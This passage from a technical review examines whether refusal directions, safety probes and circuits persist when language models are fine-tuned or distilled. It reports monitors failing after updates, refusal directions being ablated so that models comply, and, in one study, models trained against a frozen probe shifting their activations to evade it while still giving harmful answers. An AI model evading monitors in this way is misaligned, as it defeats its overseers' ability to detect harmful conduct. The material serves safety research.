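*Stitching* extends patching to a whole layer. The researcher runs an input through the early layers of one model, passes all the activations to the later layers of another, and tests how well the combination works. A child model may be able to use its parent's activations directly, without a learned map. *Representational Inertia* (2026) placed a base model's activations in its fine-tuned version this way, and reports that doing so can reverse fine-tuned behaviour. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because activations transferred near the end of the network have already been through almost all of the base model, and we should expect the output to resemble the base model's.

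When the two models use different coordinates, researchers insert a learned map T between them, which they can fit in two ways. *Direct matching* minimises the distance between the mapped activations and the receiving model's own activations on the same inputs. *Task-loss matching* trains T to make the combined model give correct answers, even if the mapped activations differ from the receiving model's own.

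Task-loss matching can succeed for the wrong reason. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested it on image classifiers in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. In one check, they stitched each layer of a network to every layer of the same network. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did so when scored by distance or accuracy. Task-loss matching did so for only 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in the other.

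They then trained detectors to distinguish a layer's natural activations from unusual ones. In most pairings, the detectors could tell activations produced by task-loss matching from natural ones, often completely, even though the combined network classified images well. The map had learned to produce unnatural activations that still led to the right answers. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where leaving the activations unchanged would have worked perfectly.

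A map trained to make the child refuse the right requests could likewise learn to detect harmful content in the parent's activations and convert it into whatever triggers refusal in the child, even if the parent never refused anything. Direct matching on general text avoids training the map on the behaviour being tested. Task-loss matching is still useful for negative results, because if the map fails even with so much freedom, that is good evidence that the two halves are incompatible.

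Stitching also needs to be tested in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that one representation can supply everything another needs without the reverse being true. If the parent distinguishes 11 reasons for refusing and the child only distinguishes refusing from complying, a map from parent to child can work perfectly, but a map back cannot recover the reasons. Almudévar and Ortega divide each stitched model's accuracy by the receiving model's normal accuracy and take the lower of the two scores.

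Two models can pass in both directions and still rely on different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) tests for this with constructed images that look different from the originals but produce nearly the same activations in the first model. The researchers fit the map on the constructed images, using the second model's responses as targets, and test it on ordinary images. If the second model relies on a cue that the first ignores, it will respond differently to the constructed images than to the originals, and the map will fit less well. This method exposed differences between image classifiers that ordinary stitching had missed. An equivalent test for refusal would find prompts that the parent represents alike and check whether the child also treats them alike.

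Safety interventions can still work after a learned map transfers them from one language model to another. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani et al., 2025) mapped steering vectors between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The mapped vectors changed refusal of harmful prompts in predictable ways and helped remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In another experiment, maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version were used to switch between the two models' behaviours.

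The method also uses smaller models to steer larger ones, so it does not require one model to descend from the other. If a mapped refusal vector works in a child checkpoint, the child has a usable counterpart to the parent's mechanism, but an unrelated model might have one too. An auditor can test for inheritance by applying the vector to the child without a map, and by comparing the mapped result with the result of the same procedure in an independently trained model.

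## Whether a rotated direction means a changed mechanism

A cosine well below 1 between the directions from two checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean that training changed the mechanism. Noise in the estimates lowers the cosine even when the direction hasn't changed, a real rotation can leave the information just as easy to use, and many different directions can produce the same behaviour. Researchers often compute only the cosine because causal transfer tests take much more work, and they may wrongly conclude that the mechanism changed.

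### Correcting a cosine for noise

As before, write the estimated differences of means as r_p + e_p for the parent and r_c + e_c for the child, with e as the sampling error. If the errors average zero and are independent of each other, the dot product of the two estimates averages r_p · r_c. But the errors still make both vectors longer. With |e|² as the average squared length of an error,

observed cosine ≈ r_p · r_c / √[(|r_p|² + |e_p|²)(|r_c|² + |e_c|²)]

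The parent's repeat cosine, which compares two separate estimates within that checkpoint, is R_p = |r_p|² / (|r_p|² + |e_p|²). The child's, R_c, has the same form. Substituting them gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_p · R_c)

For example, if the observed cosine is 0.72 and the repeat cosine is 0.80 in both checkpoints, the implied true cosine is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. The estimated angle between the directions falls from 44° to 26°.

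In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) traces this reasoning to Spearman's 1904 correction for noisy correlations. The matching formula for the repeat cosine was accurate to within 0.0015 in simulations with eleven combinations of sample size, dimension and class separation.

The repeat cosines must come from samples as large as those used for the observed cosine. If a researcher splits her prompts in half and finds a cosine of 0.80 between the directions computed from each half, she has measured the noise in half-sized samples. For the full set, the repeat cosine would be 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80), or 0.89, and the corrected cosine would be only 0.81.

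The correction fails when both directions come from the same prompts, because their errors are then not independent. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of 0.72 and the errors in the two estimates also have a cosine of 0.72. The observed cosine is then correct at 0.72, but dividing it by 0.80 gives 0.90 and hides most of a real rotation. The evaluation-awareness directions from the 7B Olmo base model and its descendants also had a cosine of 0.72, and they came from the same 16 pairs of prompts, so the correction does not apply to them.

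The correction is also unreliable when the directions are very noisy. With repeat cosines of 0.20, it multiplies any error in the observed cosine by five and can return a value above 1. It can't remove a bias that recurs in every sample either, such as harmful prompts always being longer than harmless ones.

For shared prompts, Varshney's more cautious test counts a rotation as real only if the cosine between checkpoints is clearly below the repeat cosine within the child. Shared errors can't produce this result because they raise the cosine between checkpoints. Varshney extracted refusal directions from a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion weights and from simulated low-precision copies, using 89 prompts per class. The 8-bit copy's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original. The 4-bit copy's had a cosine of 0.9647, an angle of about 15°, while the repeat cosine within that copy, measured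 between random halves of the prompts, averaged 0.9803 with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The original model's repeat cosine was almost the same, at 0.9825, so the 4-bit direction had really rotated and not just become noisier.

### Rotation with little loss of accuracy

Even a real rotation may have little effect on a monitor. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's own instruction-tuned model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

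The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words. For example, one safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos fed the prompts to every model as raw text, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, and tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training set. The table also gives the angle between each successor's difference-in-means direction and the base model's, with each coordinate first divided by its standard deviation in the base model.

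| Base model and successor | Rotation | Change in AUC | Separation kept, predicted from the angle | Separation kept, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | 83% | 91% |
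| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | 96% | 99% |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. A second test on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, gave changes between −0.015 and +0.053.

These small changes partly reflect that the two classes were easier to separate in the successors. Probes refit on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had scored on the base models. The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the refit ones.

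A high AUC is also insensitive to rotation. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres rotates by θ away from the probe's weight vector. The rotation multiplies the distance between the centres along the weight vector by cos θ and leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. A 30° rotation therefore preserves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

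Frozen probes on the distilled models kept 6 to 16 percentage points more than this prediction. One possible reason is that the clouds are not round. Suppose training rotates the whole cloud towards a dimension along which prompts vary only k times as much as they do along the probe's weight vector. The spread of the scores then shrinks along with the distance between the centres, and the share kept is

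cos θ / √(cos²θ + k² sin²θ)

For a rotation of 30°, this is 87% if k is 1, 96% if k is 0.5, and 99% if k is 0.25. For a rotation into a dimension with no variation, it is 100%.

The same pattern could also arise if the new part of the difference lies along dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because a refit probe would gain little from it then too. Tsatsos does not report the variation along these dimensions, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The excess itself is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.035 based on only four models, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent excess.

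Movement perpendicular to a probe's weight vector never changes its score, a point that Tsatsos notes Lee and Kondor (2026) also make in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. The LoRA fine-tunes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* show that the direction of movement can matter more than its size. After 25 steps on general instructions, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved 28.9 standard deviations, with a cosine of −0.001 to the probe's weight vector, and the false-alarm rate was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6. After 100 steps on safety data, the average activation had moved less, 22.3 standard deviations, but the cosine was 0.035 and the false-alarm rate was typically off by a factor of about 4.6. The component along the weight vector was only 3.5% of the movement in the safety fine-tune, but it was enough to disrupt the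 monitor.

### What the controls and the text-only classifier add

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels divided the eight prompt types into two sets of four, with one label for each possible division. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first word, and whether it was longer than the median.

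Under distillation, the safety direction rotated more than all 35 group directions in three models and less than all of them in the fourth, but only by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model. A cosine of 0.82 is therefore typical of directions in these distilled models and is not evidence that training targeted safety. Correcting for noise changed these cosines by at most 0.03, so most of the rotation is real.

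Scaling the coordinates was essential. Without it, massive activations dominated the cosine for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model, which made it range from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight training sets. A researcher who used only one training set could have reported either a drastic change or almost none.

A stable AUC also doesn't show what the probe detects. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best of them scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. The probes therefore use more than the wording these classifiers capture, but in the Llama model the margin on OR-Bench was only 0.03.

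At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. When applied to the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68%. So the error rates changed even though the AUC persisted.

The study did not measure behaviour or change activations. A probe has one weight vector, but the later layers have many and may respond to the movement that the probe ignores. The results show that a 30° rotation need not make harmful requests harder to detect, but they do not show that refusal works the same way afterwards.

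### Perpendicular vectors that produce the same behaviour

Two directions with a cosine of 0 can still have the same effect. An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2024 began with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made a small Qwen chat model answer in code. When asked how to build a bomb, for example, the model wrote a Python class called "Bomb". The experimenter then used gradient descent to find more vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16 as the original.

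The search returned 1,558 vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Roughly the first 800 mostly made the model write code, while later ones led mainly to refusals or harmful answers. The new vectors were less efficient than the original, with a length of about 20 rather than 7, and those that the experimenter shortened to 7 no longer made the model write code.

Commenters suggested that each vector might contain a small component of one true code-writing direction. Perpendicular vectors can share such a component, but the squares of their cosines with that direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share it equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of up to about 0.7, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. This would explain why the new vectors had to be longer.

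A test with averages gave mixed support. The average of 20 vectors did not produce code. One commenter pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length makes the result √n times shorter, and when the experimenter restored the length, the averages worked again. But averaging leaves a shared component unchanged, so if only that component mattered, the shorter average should have worked too, and some nonlinear effect must also be involved. The experimenter also suggested that the model stores common concepts redundantly, or that the vectors push it into states that ordinary prompts never produce.

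This is early evidence from one small model, and nobody tested whether the model uses these directions when it writes code normally. But it shows that two perpendicular steering vectors can have similar effects in the same checkpoint. If an optimiser finds one vector in the parent and another in the child, a low cosine between them is therefore very weak evidence that the mechanism changed. Difference-in-means directions are much less arbitrary, since the prompts and labels determine them.

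### Why two studies of frozen probes disagree

Rotation can also do real damage, as it did to many of Duan's frozen probes after fine-tuning. That study differs from Tsatsos's in almost every part of its design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Fine-tuning | LoRA and QLoRA on instructions, refusals or privacy data | Distillation or instruction tuning |
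| Task | Four monitors | Harmful requests |
| Input | Chat format | Raw text |
| Token position | Last prompt token | Average of the last eight |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |
| Change in AUC | Median of −0.037 after LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The choice of task explains part of the gap, because both studies usually found small changes on XSTest prompts. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor also used XSTest, and its median AUC change across all updates was −0.005. At most 12% of its fine-tuned cells had big drops, even if fine-tuning caused all of its big drops, compared with at least 43% of fine-tuned cells across all four monitors.

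Duan suggests that privacy monitors fail so often because they rely on fine details in low-variance dimensions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Rotation into such dimensions can still be harmless when a probe gives them little weight, but a probe that depends on them can fail after a small shift. Duan did not test this explanation, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models directly on handling personal information.

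However, XSTest prompts do not guarantee stability. Bakker and Louizos also used them, and fine-tuning on refusals damaged their ordinary probes much more. Some of the difference between these similar studies could arise because Bakker and Louizos report means, whereas Duan reports medians, which a few severe failures barely affect.

Layer selection is unlikely to be the main reason Tsatsos found so little change. Across all layers, the largest loss with the difference-in-means direction as the classifier was only 0.030.

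Token position is a more plausible reason. The last token of a chat prompt comes just before the answer, where post-training may change the activations most. Shire and Kim measured a larger loss at the last position, which supports this, but they also reselected the layer and the probe's regularisation for that measurement, so position may not explain the whole difference. Duan found an average loss of 0.082 for probes on the model's response, compared with 0.030 on the prompt, so the last prompt token is not the only position where probes get worse.

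Chat format alone does not seem to cause large losses. Shire and Kim compared chat models using chat templates, and no AUC changed by more than 0.005. But they averaged over many tokens, so format could still matter at the last position, where the template determines which token the probe uses. Tsatsos ran the instruction-tuned models without their normal chat format, which may have made them behave more like their base models.

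The amount of training can't explain the disagreement in any simple way, since distillation on 800,000 examples did less damage than some small LoRA fine-tunes. Training on a narrow task might more selectively move the features that a monitor uses than broad training does. But Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes, two thirds of them on safety data, lowered AUC much less than Duan's did, and Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained.

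Nobody has tested token position, input format and type of update separately on the same models. A researcher could apply both Duan's fine-tuning and ordinary instruction tuning to one base model, then train probes at the last token and on an average of several tokens, with and without the chat template. If the losses occur only at the last token, the operator could avoid them by averaging over several tokens. If they depend on the fine-tuning data at every position, the operator would need to recheck the monitor after each narrow fine-tune.

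## Whether a readable signal means the mechanism is still in use

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of calling a mechanism stable because a probe can still read its signal. Suppose a refit probe separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.95 in both parent and child. The probe tests only whether the activations contain this information, not whether the child uses it to refuse, so the child could refuse as reliably as the parent or never refuse.

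A refit probe can usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because harmfulness depends on the request's text and the residual stream starts out as a representation of that text. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. Linear probes are less flexible, but many safety datasets are easy. If the harmful prompts mention bombs and stolen cards while the harmless ones ask for recipes, a weighted count of words nearly solves the task. A probe refit on the child checkpoint can also succeed by using different information from the parent's probe. On such data, the AUC of a refit probe will stay high after almost any update that leaves the model able to process text.

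### Features a probe uses and features a model uses

A probe may draw mostly on features that have little effect on the model's output, even if the probe's direction influences behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weight vector, and then by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

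Ablating the shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's own score. The difference in flipped answers was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The researchers had also selected the shared features for their influence on the output, which gave them some advantage in this test. Still, fine-tuning could plausibly weaken the features that drive the answer and leave the probe-only ones intact. The probe would then lose little accuracy even though the behaviour had changed.

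Models can also differ in how much they use information that is readable in all of them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether category relations between words could be decoded linearly, and whether the decoded directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, decoding was often reasonably accurate, but the directions only weakly controlled its predictions.

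### Carry digits in Olmo 3

Dalton looked for this gap between two checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, one after SFT and the final one after reinforcement learning. The task was addition, where the researcher always knows the correct intermediate values, such as the 1 carried from the units column to the tens column in 47 + 38.

At the last token of the prompt, probes for the incoming carry were 71.1% accurate on the SFT checkpoint and 73.8% on the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the probes scored 57.2% and 60.8%, little or no better than guessing. The carry was about equally readable in the two checkpoints, but not very readable in either.

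Dalton then tried to make each checkpoint continue as if the carry had been 1 instead of 0, or the reverse. The problems were chosen so that this should change exactly one digit of the answer.

- **Steering along the probe's direction.** Dalton moved the activation to the average position for the opposite carry. Compared with equally large moves in random perpendicular directions, this changed the log-probability of the predicted answer, relative to the correct one, by 0.004 in the SFT checkpoint and −0.002 in the final one. Neither value differed reliably from zero.
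- **Swapping a learned subspace.** An optimiser learned which part of the activation to exchange between two problems with opposite carries. It selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet the model gave the predicted answer for only 1.6% of 64 new pairs in the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% in the final one.
- **Patching.** Replacing the activations of eight consecutive tokens never produced the predicted answer.

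These failures have several possible explanations. The model may spread the carry over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed, or encode it nonlinearly. The optimiser may have missed a subspace that works. The model may also not compute carries as the school method does, and the probes could be reading something correlated with a carry, such as two large digits in the previous column. Dalton also ran an exploratory test on 15 pairs of problems with naturally written reasoning. In that test, patching moved the target digit in the expected direction for every combination of source and receiving checkpoint, but had little effect on the answer as a whole.

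Because the interventions didn't reliably work in either checkpoint, they can't show whether a carry mechanism persisted. The rates of 1.6% and 12.5% correspond to one pair and eight pairs, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two results were independent. But Dalton trained a separate subspace for each checkpoint, so the optimiser may have found a better subspace for one of them.

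The answers themselves were fairly easy to change. Dalton gave both checkpoints complete but wrong written solutions to ten problems that both could otherwise solve. The SFT checkpoint copied the wrong answer on all ten, and the final checkpoint did so on seven.

### An edit that stays in the weights while its effect fades

Inspecting the weights can mislead an auditor in a similar way. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models, completely in the Llama models and partially in the other two. They then trained the edited models further, using either SFT on general instructions or reinforcement learning from a reward model (RLHF). About 0.1% of the SFT examples had a refusal as the answer.

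| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal and RLHF undid 2%. They used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes less of an edit's effect than SFT does.

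To check whether training had reversed the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the weight matrices W could write along the refusal direction d:

recovery = (|dᵀW_tuned| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

A value of 1 (100%) would mean that writing along d had returned to its original strength. Recovery averaged 0.4% and stayed below 2% in every run, including those where refusal returned. An auditor who checked only for the edit would have found it almost intact in SOLAR, even though the model refused as often as it had before the edit.

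*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier version presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, attributed the returning behaviour to alternate pathways around the edit. That is plausible, but Glass and colleagues did not trace these pathways, and the behaviour could still depend on the original direction even if the recovery value is small. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 inputs, and its original weights along d are spread evenly over them. The part that responds to any one input pattern is typically 1/64, or 1.6%, of the total length. If training restored only 1% of the total length, but all of it responded to the pattern that marks a harmful request, the model would regain about 64% of its original ability to write that signal along d. The simplest test, which Glass and colleagues leave to future work, is to ablate d again in the fine-tuned model. If refusals fall sharply,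 refusal still depends on d.

### High accuracy before training

The clearest evidence that readable signals can mislead comes from models that have learned almost nothing. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from initialisation to the final Instruct model. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, they computed a difference-in-means direction, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. They used each direction as a probe on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

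The AUC was about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation, and stayed high throughout training. A randomly initialised network has no concept of harm, but its activations still depend on which tokens are in the prompt, and that was enough to tell the two datasets apart.

When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints and rose as training continued. When they tested harmful prompts against versions with the same structure but harmless content, the untrained model scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Paraphrasing the harmless versions raised the early scores again because the two classes then differed in style.

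The direction computed at initialisation, applied unchanged to other checkpoints, worked poorly on early ones but reached a high AUC on later ones. A frozen-probe test that compared only initialisation with a late checkpoint could have misled a researcher into concluding that a harmfulness mechanism existed before training began.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints also failed to steer refusal reliably in the final model. Those from about step 100,000 onward had modest effects, and those from post-training had strong ones. This is weak evidence about what the early checkpoints used, because the model's internal coordinates may have changed too much during training for an early direction to work in the final model.

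### Does a fragility score reveal more?

Once a probe's accuracy reaches its ceiling, it can't show further change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes measuring how much random noise a probe tolerates. The method trains a probe on clean activations, adds noise of increasing size to the test activations, and records the *critical noise*, the first noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%. A low critical noise means the signal is fragile.

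The main experiment used 37 early checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. Critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, so the representation seems to have become much more fragile without a visible change in accuracy.

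Most of that fall came from the scale of the activations, because the same noise disturbs smaller activations more. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size at every checkpoint, critical noise changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, but this result is a reason to rescale there too, since scale also changes during training.

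A smaller experiment did find a difference in fragility. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one checkpoint separately on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on unrelated text. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 to 0.75 in all three cases. By a more precise estimate that also corrected for scale, the model trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise (1.37, against 1.75 for the fables and 1.87 for the unrelated text). The 95% interval for its difference from the fables model ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence is marginal. Even a reliable difference would show only how robustly a probe can read the signal, not whether the model uses it.

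### Checking what the text alone gives away

The easiest safeguard is to train a text-only classifier on the same labels as the probe, with the same training and test prompts. Useful inputs include single words, word pairs, prompt length and short sequences of characters. The character sequences gave Tsatsos the strongest text-only baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common label.

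An auditor can also use the baseline to estimate the largest drop the refit test could show. If a text-only classifier scores 0.92 and the parent's probe scores 0.95, the child could lose everything its parent added to the surface cues in the text, and a refit probe might still score about 0.92. The largest drop to expect is therefore about 0.03, which many researchers would report as stability.

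Matched pairs reduce how much the wording alone reveals about the label. In a harder set of sentences, Reblitz-Richardson kept the action the same and changed only one or two mild words, as in lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A classifier can still memorise those words, so Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of them. In the final OLMo 2 model, the probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a word-count classifier. At initialisation the probe scored only 0.55, so the signal it reads came from training.

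An untrained model is a useful control for the same reason. The researcher runs the whole procedure on the step-0 checkpoint, or on the same architecture with random weights, and uses that score as the baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features found in three randomly initialised models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions, and attributes the signal in the untrained models to similarities between the input embeddings.

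Shuffling the labels can't replace probing the model before it is trained. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on number-comparison tasks already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model was trained, probably because they had learned a value for each number's token. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the same tasks. Shuffling detects overfitting, but it also destroys the link between tokens and labels, so it can't show how much that link contributes. A single shuffle can also mislead. Over 20 random labellings, Maruyama and Pace found an average AUC of 0.51, but individual runs at late checkpoints scored far above or below that.

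A probe that passes all these checks reads something the model computed from the text. Testing whether the model then acts on it still requires an intervention.

### Why a monitor may not need the mechanism

Operators of monitors can argue that they don't need to know whether the mechanism is still in use. A probe that flags harmful requests is useful whether or not the model uses the same signal to refuse them. The operator needs the probe to be accurate on realistic traffic and to have a threshold that still works after the update.

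Internal signals can also be more informative than the text. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes on the internal state of safety classifiers to find their mistakes. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29 to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. A text-only control caught 7 to 56%, and it trailed the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination.

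This reply works best for monitors that classify inputs. But a monitor for deception or harmful intent is meant to detect the model's conduct, so an operator needs evidence that the signal still correlates with that conduct after an update. If the model doesn't use the signal, training can change the conduct without changing the signal.

Training against a probe can also separate the readable signal from the mechanism. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. With a frozen probe, the models learned to move their activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to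 between 63% and 75%.

After training, new linear probes could still detect both harmful content and dishonesty. In the models trained against updated probes, the new probes separated harmful from benign answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two starting models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the starting models. This supports the monitoring reply, since an operator who refits the probe can still detect harmful content even after training against probes.

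The same figures are poor evidence that a mechanism persisted. One of the starting models was a Llama chat model whose refusal direction had been removed, so it complied with harmful requests. After training, it mostly avoided giving harmful answers, yet the AUC of a new probe changed by no more than 0.02. It rarely refused, and instead gave answers such as a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas when asked how to make a bomb. Attempts to remove a refusal direction from the models trained against updated probes barely changed how harmful their answers were, whereas the same procedure made the standard Llama model comply.

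These new probes were trained and tested on labeled answers from an existing dataset. They show that the models still represent harmfulness in text they are given. An operator who wants to catch a model's own harmful or dishonest answers should also test the probe on answers the updated model writes.

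## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Circuit discovery can return quite different circuits for the same computation, even within one checkpoint. A difference between the parent's circuit and the child's therefore does not by itself show that the mechanism changed.

### How researchers find and compare circuits

Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs). An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B has about 80,000 edges, and Llama 3.1 8B has around a million.

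Each test prompt comes with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time, replaces each edge's value with the one from the corrupted prompt, and drops the edge if the output stays close enough to the full model's. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and the researcher keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 5%.

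The researcher runs the same method on both checkpoints and compares the two sets of edges, A and B, with the *Jaccard index*:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their Jaccard index J is 60/140, or 0.43. In general, two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their edges have J = s/(2 − s). The same index works for nodes.

A circuit should also be *faithful*, which means that it reproduces the behaviour when only its own edges carry their normal values. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common score:

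faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and scores can go above 1 or below 0.

### The overlap to expect by chance and from repetition

Suppose two circuits each contain a random fraction p of all edges. Each then contains about a fraction p of the other's edges, so s = p and the expected overlap is p/(2 − p). If p is 5%, the expected overlap is about 0.026.

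Random edges are an easy baseline to beat, because discovery methods select some types of edge disproportionately often. In one Qwen2.5-7B circuit from *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), edges between an attention head and an MLP made up 30% of the circuit but less than 5% of the graph. Drawing random edges with that circuit's mix of types raises the expected overlap from 0.026 to about 0.07.

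The more useful comparison is the overlap between circuits found in repeated runs on one checkpoint, each with fresh prompts. This is the highest overlap to expect between checkpoints, much as the repeat cosine is the highest cosine to expect for directions. If two runs on the parent overlap by 0.40, an overlap of 0.40 between parent and child is no evidence of change.

### Seventy-five circuits for two kinds of variation

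*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this ceiling in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, after which the model had to repeat the target.

The rule doesn't depend on the words used. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC three times per condition with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The values in the chance column below come from applying the formula above to the average circuit size.

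| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Overlap between bands | Overlap between repeats in one band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.557 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.385 |

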